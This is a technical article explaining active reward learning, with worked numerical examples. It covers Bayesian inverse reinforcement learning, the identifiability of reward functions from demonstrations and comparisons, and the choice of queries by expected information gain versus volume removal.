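# Active learning of reward functions under a prior over candidate rewards

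## How a reward function is inferred from demonstrations and comparisons

Active reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner) works out what a person (the expert) values by choosing what to ask them. The learner represents those values as a reward function, which assigns every situation a number, higher for better. It starts with a set of possible reward functions, called candidate rewards, and a probability for each. It then makes a query, such as asking the expert for a demonstration from some starting point or asking which of two courses of action is better. The learner updates the probabilities based on the reply and uses them to choose its next query.

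People infer reward functions because writing them by hand is hard. To specify good driving, for example, someone would have to decide how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*, 2018). Driving well in front of a camera is much easier. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a known reward to good behaviour. The choice of queries matters because expert time is scarce. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues also point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the risky situations in which a system most needs to behave reliably may be rare in the data people produce naturally.

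### A grid with mud in it

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, the actions available in them, transition probabilities that say where each action leads, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. Take away the reward and what remains is the environment, which the learner usually knows in full. A very small example has six squares:

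| | | |
|---|---|---|
| start | mud | goal |
| plain | plain | plain |

A walker starts at the top left and moves one square at a time until they reach the goal. Every move succeeds, and the walker collects a reward on entering each square. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following it. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, so with γ = 0.9 each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

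On a large map nobody would want to learn a separate number for every square. Many methods therefore assume that the reward is linear in features:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(s)$$

The φ's are known properties of a state and the w's are weights. In the grid there are two features, "is the goal" and "is muddy". All muddy squares share one weight, so anything learned about one applies to the others. Suppose the learner knows that the goal's weight is 10 but does not know the mud's. Returns are also linear in the weights. The short path through the mud has return $w_{\text{mud}} + 0.9 \times 10$. The detour along the bottom row takes four moves and has return $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, which does not depend on $w_{\text{mud}}$.

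To judge a single action, one needs to know what it leads to. The optimal value of an action, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking that action now and acting as well as possible ever after. With s′ as the state the action leads to, it satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Suppose the learner considers only two candidate rewards, one in which mud is harmless (weight 0) and one in which it is penalized (weight −4). Going right from the start is worth 9 if mud is harmless and 5 if it is penalized. Going down is worth 7.29 in both cases.

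The same vocabulary applies well beyond grids. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as an MDP. The state is the text so far, the actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and each transition appends the chosen token. Everything is known except the reward, which has to be learned from data about people's preferences.

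### What a demonstration or a comparison is evidence of

An expert who never made mistakes would settle the matter of the mud in one move. Real experts do make mistakes, and the learner needs a model of how often. Nearly all of this literature uses the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the expert picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). For a demonstrated action the value is the Q-value under the candidate reward R, and the likelihood is a softmax:

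$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a')}}$$

For a comparison the expert sees two trajectories, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and says which is better. The options are the two trajectories and their values are their returns, written here as R(ξ). This gives the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired choices:

$$P(\xi_1 \text{ preferred} \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_2)}}$$

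Only the gap between the two returns matters. A gap of zero makes the answer a coin toss.

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the expert picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random and gives no information about the reward. As β goes to infinity, the expert always picks the best option, so each choice rules out every candidate reward under which another option was better. On the grid with β = 1, an expert who thinks mud is harmless goes down 15% of the time, and one who thinks it is costly goes down 91% of the time. The value of β depends on the units of reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Most papers treat β as known. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, instead give it a prior and infer it together with the reward.

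*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann rule by supposing we know only that the expert's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. The distribution that assumes least beyond that, the one with maximum entropy, is the Boltzmann distribution, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. This is a decent argument for using the rule as a default, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the rule describes imperfect optimisation and doesn't model someone who is still learning what they like. A single β also assumes that the expert attends to every feature at once, which is why *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature its own coefficient on each query.

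Jeon and colleagues also show that demonstrations and comparisons are the same kind of evidence with different sets of options. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown, and in a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the expert could have produced. Their example is a grid containing a rug, where the reward weighs keeping off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If both trajectories in a comparison end at the goal, a perfectly reliable answer eliminates the candidate rewards that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about the value of reaching the goal. A demonstration of walking round the rug to the goal also eliminates candidates that favour missing the goal or dirtying the rug, because the expert passed up paths that did those things. However, the learner has to assume what the expert's options were, since nobody shows the expert the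 full set, and it will draw the wrong conclusions if it assumes the wrong set.

### Bayes' rule on one observed step

The learner's probabilities before an observation are its prior, and those after it are its posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(R \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(a \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

Start with even odds on the two candidate rewards, take β = 1, and watch the expert step down from the start. The posterior probability that mud is costly is

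$$\frac{0.908 \times 0.5}{0.908 \times 0.5 + 0.153 \times 0.5} \approx 0.86$$

If the expert starts again and steps down a second time, the likelihoods multiply and the probability rises to 97%. How much one observation changes the probability depends heavily on β. The first step down would raise it only to 55% with β = 0.1, but to above 99.9% with β = 5.

The transition probabilities affect this calculation only through the Q-values. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of the environment's observed responses is the same under every candidate reward, so it cancels.

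The denominator of the softmax does not cancel in the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) first applied Bayes' rule to this problem in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but their formula for the posterior kept only the numerator and treated the rest as a constant. On the grid, that would be a serious error. Going down is worth 7.29 under both candidates, so the numerator alone would leave the learner at even odds after it had watched the expert turn away from the mud. The evidence is the value the expert gave up by not going right, which enters only through the denominator. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the original choice of likelihood ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. Later papers write out the full sum over actions.

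The posterior over two candidate rewards can be computed with simple arithmetic, but when the candidates form a continuum, the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral that seldom has a closed form. Evaluating the likelihood of even one candidate also requires solving the whole MDP for its Q-values.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

To compare queries, the learner needs a measure of how unsure it is. Entropy serves for this:

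$$H(R) = -\sum_R P(R)\log_2 P(R)$$

Uncertainty is measured in bits. Even odds on two candidates give 1 bit, four equally likely candidates give 2, and certainty gives 0. After the expert steps down, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14, and the learner has 0.60 bits left. If the expert had gone right, the learner would have had 0.46 bits left, because that reply is slightly more decisive.

Before asking, the learner does not know which reply will come, but it can average over them. Mutual information is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the reply:

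$$I(R;A) = H(R) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(R \mid A = a)$$

Averaged over the two candidate rewards, the expert in the grid goes down with probability 0.53 and right with probability 0.47. The remaining entropy averages 0.53 bits, so asking for one action at the start provides an average of 0.47 bits of information. A single surprising reply can leave a learner less certain than before, but replies cannot increase its uncertainty on average because mutual information is never negative.

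Some queries, however, provide no information about which candidate reward is correct. Suppose the learner queries the expert for one action at the bottom right square, just below the goal. Going up is worth 10, while going left wastes two moves and is worth 8.1. These values are the same whether the mud is harmless or penalized, so the expert's reply has the same probabilities under both candidates, and repeating the query leaves the learner at even odds.

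That square illustrates the problem with passive collection, which means taking data as they come or by a fixed rule such as sampling states at random. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis work in this setting. They assume the learner has no influence over the expert's surroundings, so they do not need to design queries. With active selection, the learner uses its current posterior to choose each query. In the version that Bajgar, Gould and colleagues study, the learner picks a starting state, receives a demonstration from there, updates the posterior and repeats until it reaches the limit on demonstrations. On the grid, a passive learner might collect most of its data from the bottom right square, which an active learner would never query.

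### Wanting the reward, or wanting to act well

Which queries are good also depends on why someone wants to learn the reward. Sometimes they want to know the reward itself, as in research on what motivates mice in a maze, which Bajgar, Gould and colleagues mention. The natural aim is then to minimise the entropy of the posterior. More often, they want to use the reward to build a machine that does the task. The learner's apprentice policy is the behaviour it would adopt given its current posterior. The regret of a policy is the value it loses, under the true reward, compared with the best available policy.

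Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner can minimise expected regret by averaging the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and following a policy that is optimal for that average. This works because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the candidates equals its value under the average candidate.

The grid shows how far the two aims can diverge. At even odds the mud's average weight is −2, so going right is worth 7 and going down is worth 7.29, and the apprentice already takes the detour. The expert's step down shifts the average weight to −3.4 and removes 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the reward, but it doesn't change the apprentice's route. The apprentice's expected regret falls from 0.86 to 0.25 only because the candidate reward under which the detour is a mistake has become less likely. A step to the right would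 have moved the average to −0.4 and changed the apprentice's route.

A learner that only has to act well can leave much about the reward unknown. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. The learner can even outperform a Boltzmann-rational expert, because it need not copy the expert's occasional mistakes. Learning the reward is still useful because it can be reused when the environment changes. If the mud moves, a learner that knows the penalty for crossing it can plan a new route, while a policy learned for the old layout may be useless.

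### Origins

Kalman posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in 1964, in control theory, for linear systems with quadratic costs. Stuart Russell named it inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. In Ramachandran and Amir's restatement, his task was to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of the environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set was inconveniently large and always included the reward that is zero everywhere, so they chose one member by a heuristic, preferring rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead kept a probability distribution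 over rewards, which also let them learn from fallible experts and incomplete demonstrations, but their learner did not choose its data. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) let the learner request demonstrations in the states where its posterior left the expert's policy most uncertain. On a 15 × 15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, this matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a third of the samples. On a 10 × 10 grid where every square had an independent reward, they found no apparent advantage, because the expert's action in one state then gave too little information about the other states.

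## What observations in one environment cannot reveal

On the mud grid, a learner that kept asking at the bottom right square would learn nothing, but it could learn something by asking at the start instead. If two candidate rewards produce the same behaviour in every state of an environment, no number of demonstrations there can distinguish them. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would recover it, up to differences that never affect behaviour. Demonstrations in a single environment are usually not enough to identify the reward. How much they leave undetermined depends on how the expert makes mistakes and which rewards the learner considers.

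### The rewards that make a policy optimal

If an expert never errs and the learner has seen what they do in every state, the learner knows the expert's policy, π. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives an exact test of whether a given reward makes π optimal.

Let the vector R list each state's reward, which the expert collects on entering it. Row s of the matrix $P_a$ holds the probabilities of each next state after action a in state s, and $P_\pi$ is the same matrix for an expert who follows π. Write u for the worth of entering each state and following π from then on. This is the state's own reward plus the discounted worth of wherever π leads:

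$$u = R + \gamma P_\pi u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$$

Taking action a once and following π afterwards is worth $P_a u$. A policy is optimal exactly when no such one-step departure gains anything in any state, which means that $P_\pi u \ge P_a u$ in every row. Substituting for u gives the Ng–Russell condition:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every action } a$$

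The learner knows everything to the left of R, so each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Together with upper and lower limits on each reward, these inequalities enclose a polytope, a region with flat faces. The expert's policy is optimal under every reward function in this region. Watching the expert for longer does not shrink the region, because the inequalities already use the complete policy.

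On the mud grid, the goal has reward g and the mud has reward m. If the expert takes the detour, the inequality at the start square is m + 0.9g ≤ 0.729g, or m ≤ −0.171g. The other squares only require that g is not negative. If the learner knows that g is 10, the expert's complete policy shows only that the mud penalty is at least 1.71, so penalties of 2 and 200 fit equally well.

Any constant reward fits every policy, as the zero reward does. If all states have the same reward c, then u equals c/(1 − γ) everywhere and both sides of each inequality are equal, so the polytope always contains the constant reward.

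### Differences that never matter and differences that might

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if the same policies are optimal under both in every environment one could build on the same states. They prove that this holds exactly when one reward can be turned into the other by multiplying it by a positive number and adding the same constant to every state. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states are equivalent, because subtracting 1 from each value in the first and dividing by 3 gives the second.

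Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which behavior is optimal, so an expert's behavior cannot distinguish between the two versions. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. It can be handled by convention, by rescaling every reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They also include the constant reward under this term. An expert with a constant reward is indifferent and may act in any way, so no series of experiments could rule that reward out.

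Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the best behavior only if the process never stops, as in their setting. The mud grid stops at the goal. If 2 were added to the reward of every square there, wandering over the plain squares forever would be worth 20, more than either route to the goal, so a rational expert would never go to the goal.

The remaining ambiguity is experimental unidentifiability, where the rewards lead to the same behaviour in this environment but different behaviour in some other environment. Amin and Singh draw a walled grid in which the agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. This policy fits two explanations. Either only x is rewarding, or a second square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. In a second layout of the walls, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the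 agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which limits how much more x can be worth.

### What a fallible expert gives away

A perfect expert makes the same choice whether the best action is better by 0.01 or by 100. A Boltzmann-rational expert's choices provide more evidence, because it makes a mistake less often when the mistake would lose more reward. If the learner knows β, it can infer the size of each preference from how often the expert chooses each action, and this determines the scale of the reward. Unequal frequencies also rule out a constant reward, since a Boltzmann-rational expert with no preferences would choose all actions equally often.

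However, these preferences are between Q-values, and a Q-value mixes the reward of the next step with everything that follows. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out exactly what this mixing hides about the reward. Their expert is entropy-regularized, which means it maximises its return plus λ times the entropy of its choices, and so deliberately acts somewhat randomly. The resulting policy is again a softmax, with λ in place of 1/β. Its Q-values account for the expert's future randomness, whereas the Boltzmann-rational formula assumes perfect play after the current step.

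Let V(s) be the total, bonus included, that this expert can expect from state s, and let T be the transition probabilities. The reward here depends on the state and the action. Taking logarithms of the softmax gives

$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') - V(s)$$

The learner can observe the left side but knows neither R nor V. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be anything. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy with v as its value function:

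$$R_v(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

We can check this by adding the discounted future value to $R_v$, which gives the Q-value λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Since v(s) is the same for every action in a state, it cancels in the softmax, which returns π. The value of a state under a softmax expert is $\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, which equals v(s) because the action probabilities sum to 1. The equation for the value function has only one solution, so v is the value function.

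Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

A chain of three states shows how different the surviving rewards can be. The expert can move left or right, and a move into the wall at either end leaves them where they are. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose unlimited demonstrations show that the expert goes right 80% of the time in every state. Two choices of v give these rewards:

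| Move | Reward A, v = (0, 0, 0) | Reward B, v = (0, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Right from 1 | −0.22 | −4.72 |
| Left from 1 (stays) | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Right from 2 | −0.22 | −4.22 |
| Left from 2 | −1.61 | 3.39 |
| Right from 3 (stays) | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Left from 3 | −1.61 | 3.89 |

Under A the expert likes going right for its own sake, whereas under B every move left gives a higher immediate reward and the expert goes right for the reward that comes later. In state 2 under B, going right is worth −4.22 + 0.9 × 10 = 4.78 and going left is worth 3.39. The gap is 1.39, the same as under A, so the expert goes right with probability 80% in both cases.

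A and B differ by potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues use the theorem of Cao and colleagues to show that any two rewards with the same entropy-regularized policy differ by potential shaping.

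An algorithm that returns a single reward from this family chooses it by assumption. Cao and colleagues argue that many existing methods in effect take v to be constant, which amounts to assuming the expert never looks ahead. On the chain, such a method would return A even if the true reward were B.

### How a second environment removes the ambiguity

Suppose the learner can also watch an expert who has the same reward but cares only about the next step (γ = 0). Rewards A and B now lead to very different behaviour. In state 2, the expert goes right 80% of the time under A and 0.05% of the time under B.

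The learner can calculate v without being given A and B beforehand. In each state, it compares the log-odds of going right under the two discount factors. With γ = 0, these equal the difference in immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, they also include 0.9 times the difference in v between the two destinations. If B is true, the log-odds in state 1 are 1.39 for the far-sighted expert and −3.11 for the short-sighted one. Subtracting the second from the first gives 4.5, so v is higher in state 2 than in state 1 by 4.5/0.9 = 5. The same calculation in state 2 shows that v is higher in state 3 than in state 1 by 10. Only a constant added to every v remains unknown, and it adds a constant to every reward.

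Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two experts who share a reward but differ in discount factor or transition probabilities. Each policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of an unknown value function, and setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for every state and action. If the equations have a unique solution apart from constants, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a computable test. The test stacks the matrices $I - \gamma_1 T^1_a$ and $I - \gamma_2 T^2_a$ side by side, with one block of rows for each action, and checks whether the rank is 2n − 1. On a grid of 100 squares with slightly random moves, changing either the amount of randomness or the discount factor was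 enough to pass this test.

Passing the check does not guarantee an accurate answer. Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated action frequencies cause large errors in the reward if the equations are close to having other solutions.

This approach fails when the expert's actions cannot affect some part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market. For example, if a token must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard at every step, a bonus on black squares and an equal penalty on white ones would arrive on the same schedule whatever the expert did, at any discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove that such variables make the reward unidentifiable from any number of experts, even if the variables' own dynamics differ between environments.

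This ambiguity may do no harm. A learner has no practical need to know whether the expert enjoys sunshine if no one's actions can change the weather. In a windy grid of 400 states, Rolland and colleagues never recovered the true reward. But once they had observed four experts under different winds, further experts added nothing, and the reward they inferred was good enough to train an optimal policy for winds that none of the experts had faced.

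One environment can also be enough if the learner starts with fewer candidate rewards. No reward that depends on the state alone would make an expert go right 80% of the time in all three states of the chain, so a learner that considered only such rewards would reject both A and B. When a state-only reward does fit the policy, Cao and colleagues give conditions under which it is unique up to a constant. In a standard model of how firms invest, with an uncontrollable productivity shock, Rolland and colleagues could not identify an unrestricted reward from two environments. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they recovered it exactly, though a reward recovered this way is only as reliable as the assumption.

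A deadline has a similar effect to a second environment, because an expert just before the deadline has little future left to consider. Cao and colleagues show that a reward that does not change over time is then identifiable up to a constant if the learner knows the final payoff and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

### What each kind of data leaves open

A learner can also make queries that don't ask for demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists, for each kind of data, the changes to a reward that a learner cannot detect from that data within one environment. The "noisy" rows below assume Boltzmann-rational answers with a known β.

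| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal, including rescaling and shaping |
| Noisy action probabilities in every state | Shaping, and any redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states that keeps its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and changes to steps that no trajectory reaches |
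| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to impossible steps only |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rescaling and changes to impossible steps, and in some environments any change that keeps rewards in the same order and zero at zero |

If every trajectory on the chain starts in state 1, comparing whole trajectories cannot separate A from B, because shaping changes all their returns by the same amount. Comparing short fragments can still separate them, because an expert choosing between one step right and one step left from state 2 would usually prefer right under reward A and almost always prefer left under reward B.

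This works only if the expert judges a fragment solely by the reward collected within it. An expert who also gave credit for the state where the fragment ended would add the future value back in, and A and B would again produce the same answers. Before relying on comparisons of short clips, one should therefore ask the people comparing the clips what they think they are judging.

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the frequency of an answer measures the gap in reward between the options. With β = 1, an expert who prefers a single step to doing nothing 73% of the time assigns that step a reward of about 1. An expert who never errs prefers it 100% of the time, whether the reward is 1 or 50. The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. If three trajectories are worth 0, 1 and 3, an even gamble between the worst and the best beats the middle one. If they are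 worth 0, 1 and 1.5, it does not, even though the order is the same. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. It also requires knowing β, the expert's rationality, without which far less is identifiable.

The redistribution in the table's second row can cause serious errors if the learner later moves to another environment. Suppose a step lands in mud half the time and on dry ground otherwise. Demonstrations show only the step's average reward. If that average is −2, mud might be worth −4 and dry ground 0, or both might be worth −2. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can assign any average reward to an action whose transition probabilities have changed. This problem disappears if the reward depends only on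 the state and the action.

Most of these ambiguities are harmless for planning in the original environment. Skalse and colleagues find that any one of the noisy sources in the table is enough to determine an optimal policy there, as are demonstrations by a perfect expert, but error-free comparisons sometimes are not.

### Why the odds never move

A Bayesian learner always has a posterior, so it can always produce an answer, including where the data cannot. Suppose two candidate rewards, R₁ and R₂, give every possible reply to every available query the same probability:

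$$P(y\mid q,R_1) = P(y\mid q,R_2)\quad\text{for all available } q \text{ and all } y$$

Let h be a history of t queries and replies, in which each reply depends only on the query and the true reward. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid h)}{P(R_2\mid h)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{P(y_i\mid q_i,R_1)}{P(y_i\mid q_i,R_2)}$$

The learner chooses each query based on the earlier history, without knowing the true reward, so the probability of that choice is the same under both candidates and cancels. Every remaining factor is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds after any number of queries, however the learner chose them.

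The probabilities of A and B can still change. Suppose the learner on the chain gives A and B a prior probability of 25% each and gives 50% to a third reward under which the expert would usually go left. It starts with 1.5 bits of uncertainty. If A or B is true, demonstrations will eventually rule out the third reward, and A and B will rise to 50% each. One bit of uncertainty will then remain, however many demonstrations the learner requests. If the prior had instead favoured A over B by nine to one, the learner would end up 90% sure of A, and its preference for A over B would come entirely from the prior.

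While the apprentice stays on the original chain, this does no harm, because going right is optimal under A, under B and under any average of the two. If the apprentice moves to a setting where only the next reward counts, however, it would go left in state 2, because at even odds the average reward there is 0.89 for going left and −2.22 for going right. That is a mistake if A is true, and no further demonstration on the original chain could correct it.

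The proof covers only the queries available to the learner. If these also included the short-sighted expert, a single observed move to the right from state 2 would shift the odds by more than 1,600 to 1 in favour of A. This is why Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environment as well as observe the expert in it.

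## Scoring a question by the information its answer should bring

A learner needs an acquisition function to score the questions it could ask and choose among them. A natural choice is the expected information gain (EIG), which is the expected fall in the entropy of the reward after the expert answers. This is the mutual information between the reward and the answer, as in the mud grid example. A robot that asks people to compare pairs of trajectories may have hundreds of thousands of possible questions, so the score also has to be quick to compute.

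### The learner's uncertainty and the expert's

Let q be a comparison of two trajectories and y the expert's answer. Computing the EIG as on the grid, from the entropy before and after each answer, means working out a new posterior for every answer to every question. There is an easier way. Writing out the two entropies turns the EIG into an average of log-ratios between posterior and prior:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = \sum_R\sum_y P(R)\,P(y\mid q,R)\,\log_2\frac{P(R\mid y,q)}{P(R)}$$

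By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals P(y | q, R) / P(y | q), where P(y | q) is the probability of the answer averaged over the candidate rewards. Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(y\mid q) - \sum_R P(R)\,H(y\mid q,R)$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the expert will answer. The second is the expert's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the candidate rewards. This second term is large when the expert values the two trajectories nearly equally and so chooses almost at random. The best questions therefore have answers that the learner cannot predict but the expert can give reliably.

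At the start square of the mud grid, the learner's uncertainty about the expert's move is 0.997 bits and the expert's own uncertainty averages 0.530 bits. The difference is 0.47 bits, as before. The information gained can't exceed the learner's uncertainty, so a choice among K options brings at most log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for two options.

Scoring a question by the information its answer should bring is an idea much older than reward learning. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's entropy to measure how much an experiment would add to the knowledge expressed in a prior. Lindley applied the measure to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision, and the same distinction separates learning a reward from acting well. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, applied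 the approach to learning programs that choose their own data, and derived three criteria that differ in what the program is meant to learn about.

In practice the learner usually stands in for its posterior with M sampled reward functions, $w_1,\dots,w_M$. It can draw them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits reward functions in proportion to their probability. The score then becomes

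$$\text{EIG}(q)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{M}P(y\mid q,w_i)\,\log_2\frac{M\,P(y\mid q,w_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}P(y\mid q,w_j)}$$

This is exactly the EIG for a learner whose only candidate rewards are the M samples, all equally likely. If the reward is linear in features, computing each probability requires only the features of the two trajectories and the sampled weights. The learner doesn't have to solve an MDP, because a comparison depends on the returns of the trajectories shown and not on Q-values. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) used 100 samples. They generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, computed their features in advance, and scored every pair each time the learner needed a question.

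### Two questions with unpredictable answers

Suppose a learner considers two candidate rewards, R₁ and R₂, equally likely, and can ask an expert either of two questions, each comparing two trajectories. In the "opposed" question, the expert would choose the first trajectory 95% of the time under R₁ and 5% of the time under R₂. With β = 1, these probabilities arise when the first trajectory is worth 2.94 more than the second under R₁ and 2.94 less under R₂. In the "coin-flip" question, the two trajectories are worth the same under both rewards.

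| | Opposed question | Coin-flip question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the first answer if R₁ is true | 95% | 50% |
| Chance of the first answer if R₂ is true | 5% | 50% |
| Learner's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expert's own uncertainty | 0.29 bits | 1 bit |
| EIG | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |

The learner can't predict the answer to either question. For the opposed question, this is because it is uncertain which reward is true, and the answer will move its odds from 50–50 to 95–5. For the coin-flip question, the expert doesn't know the answer either, so the answer is pure noise and leaves the learner's odds at 50–50.

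A learner that scored these questions only by its uncertainty about the answer could not distinguish between them. This approach is common in active learning, and one of the most popular scores for reward learning has the same defect.

### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a simulated car learn how people want it to drive by asking them to compare trajectories. The learner chose each question to remove as much volume as possible from the space of candidate rewards. This approach learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions, and it became a standard one in robotics.

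The volume comes from Bayes' rule with the last step left out. When an answer arrives, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihood of that answer. Before rescaling, the products add up to P(y | q), which is less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. Averaging over the possible answers gives the score:

$$\text{VR}(q)=\sum_y P(y\mid q)\big(1-P(y\mid q)\big)=1-\sum_y P(y\mid q)^2$$

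For both questions in the table, each answer has an overall probability of one half, so both questions score 0.5. The coin-flip question removes half the volume, but it removes the same share from each candidate, so rescaling restores the original odds.

EIG and volume removal rank questions differently because experts make mistakes, especially when the options are close. If the expert never erred, every likelihood would be 0 or 1, so removing volume would mean eliminating candidates, and the expert's own uncertainty would be zero. For comparisons of two options, both methods would then rank questions in the same order.

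In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot that clears plates from a table must learn how fast its user would like it to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal favours a question that cuts the range in half, such as whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better, but few people could tell those speeds apart.

If the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the user's preferred speed, and β = 1, the rewards for 4.9 and 5.1 m/s never differ by more than 0.2. The user therefore picks the better speed at most 55% of the time, and the question should bring about 0.007 bits. Asking about 2.5 and 7.5 m/s divides the range at the same point but should bring 0.74 bits, about a hundred times as much, although both questions score 0.5 for volume removal.

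The extreme case is a question whose options are all the same trajectory. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher for volume removal, although the answer cannot reveal anything. For a question with K options, the answer probabilities P(y | q) add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at K × (1/K)² = 1/K. The score is 1 minus this sum, so it cannot exceed 1 − 1/K. If the K options are identical, the expert picks each with probability 1/K whatever the true reward is, and the question reaches this maximum. Its EIG is zero, the lowest possible value.

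The proof printed in the paper contains a slip, which Bıyık (2022) repeats in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. It squares each candidate's answer probability and then averages over the candidates, when it should average first and then square, as in the proof above. With the printed order, the opposed question would score 0.095 instead of 0.5, although the paper says that such a question ties with a coin flip. The theorem still holds, because the formula used for the paper's computations averages before squaring.

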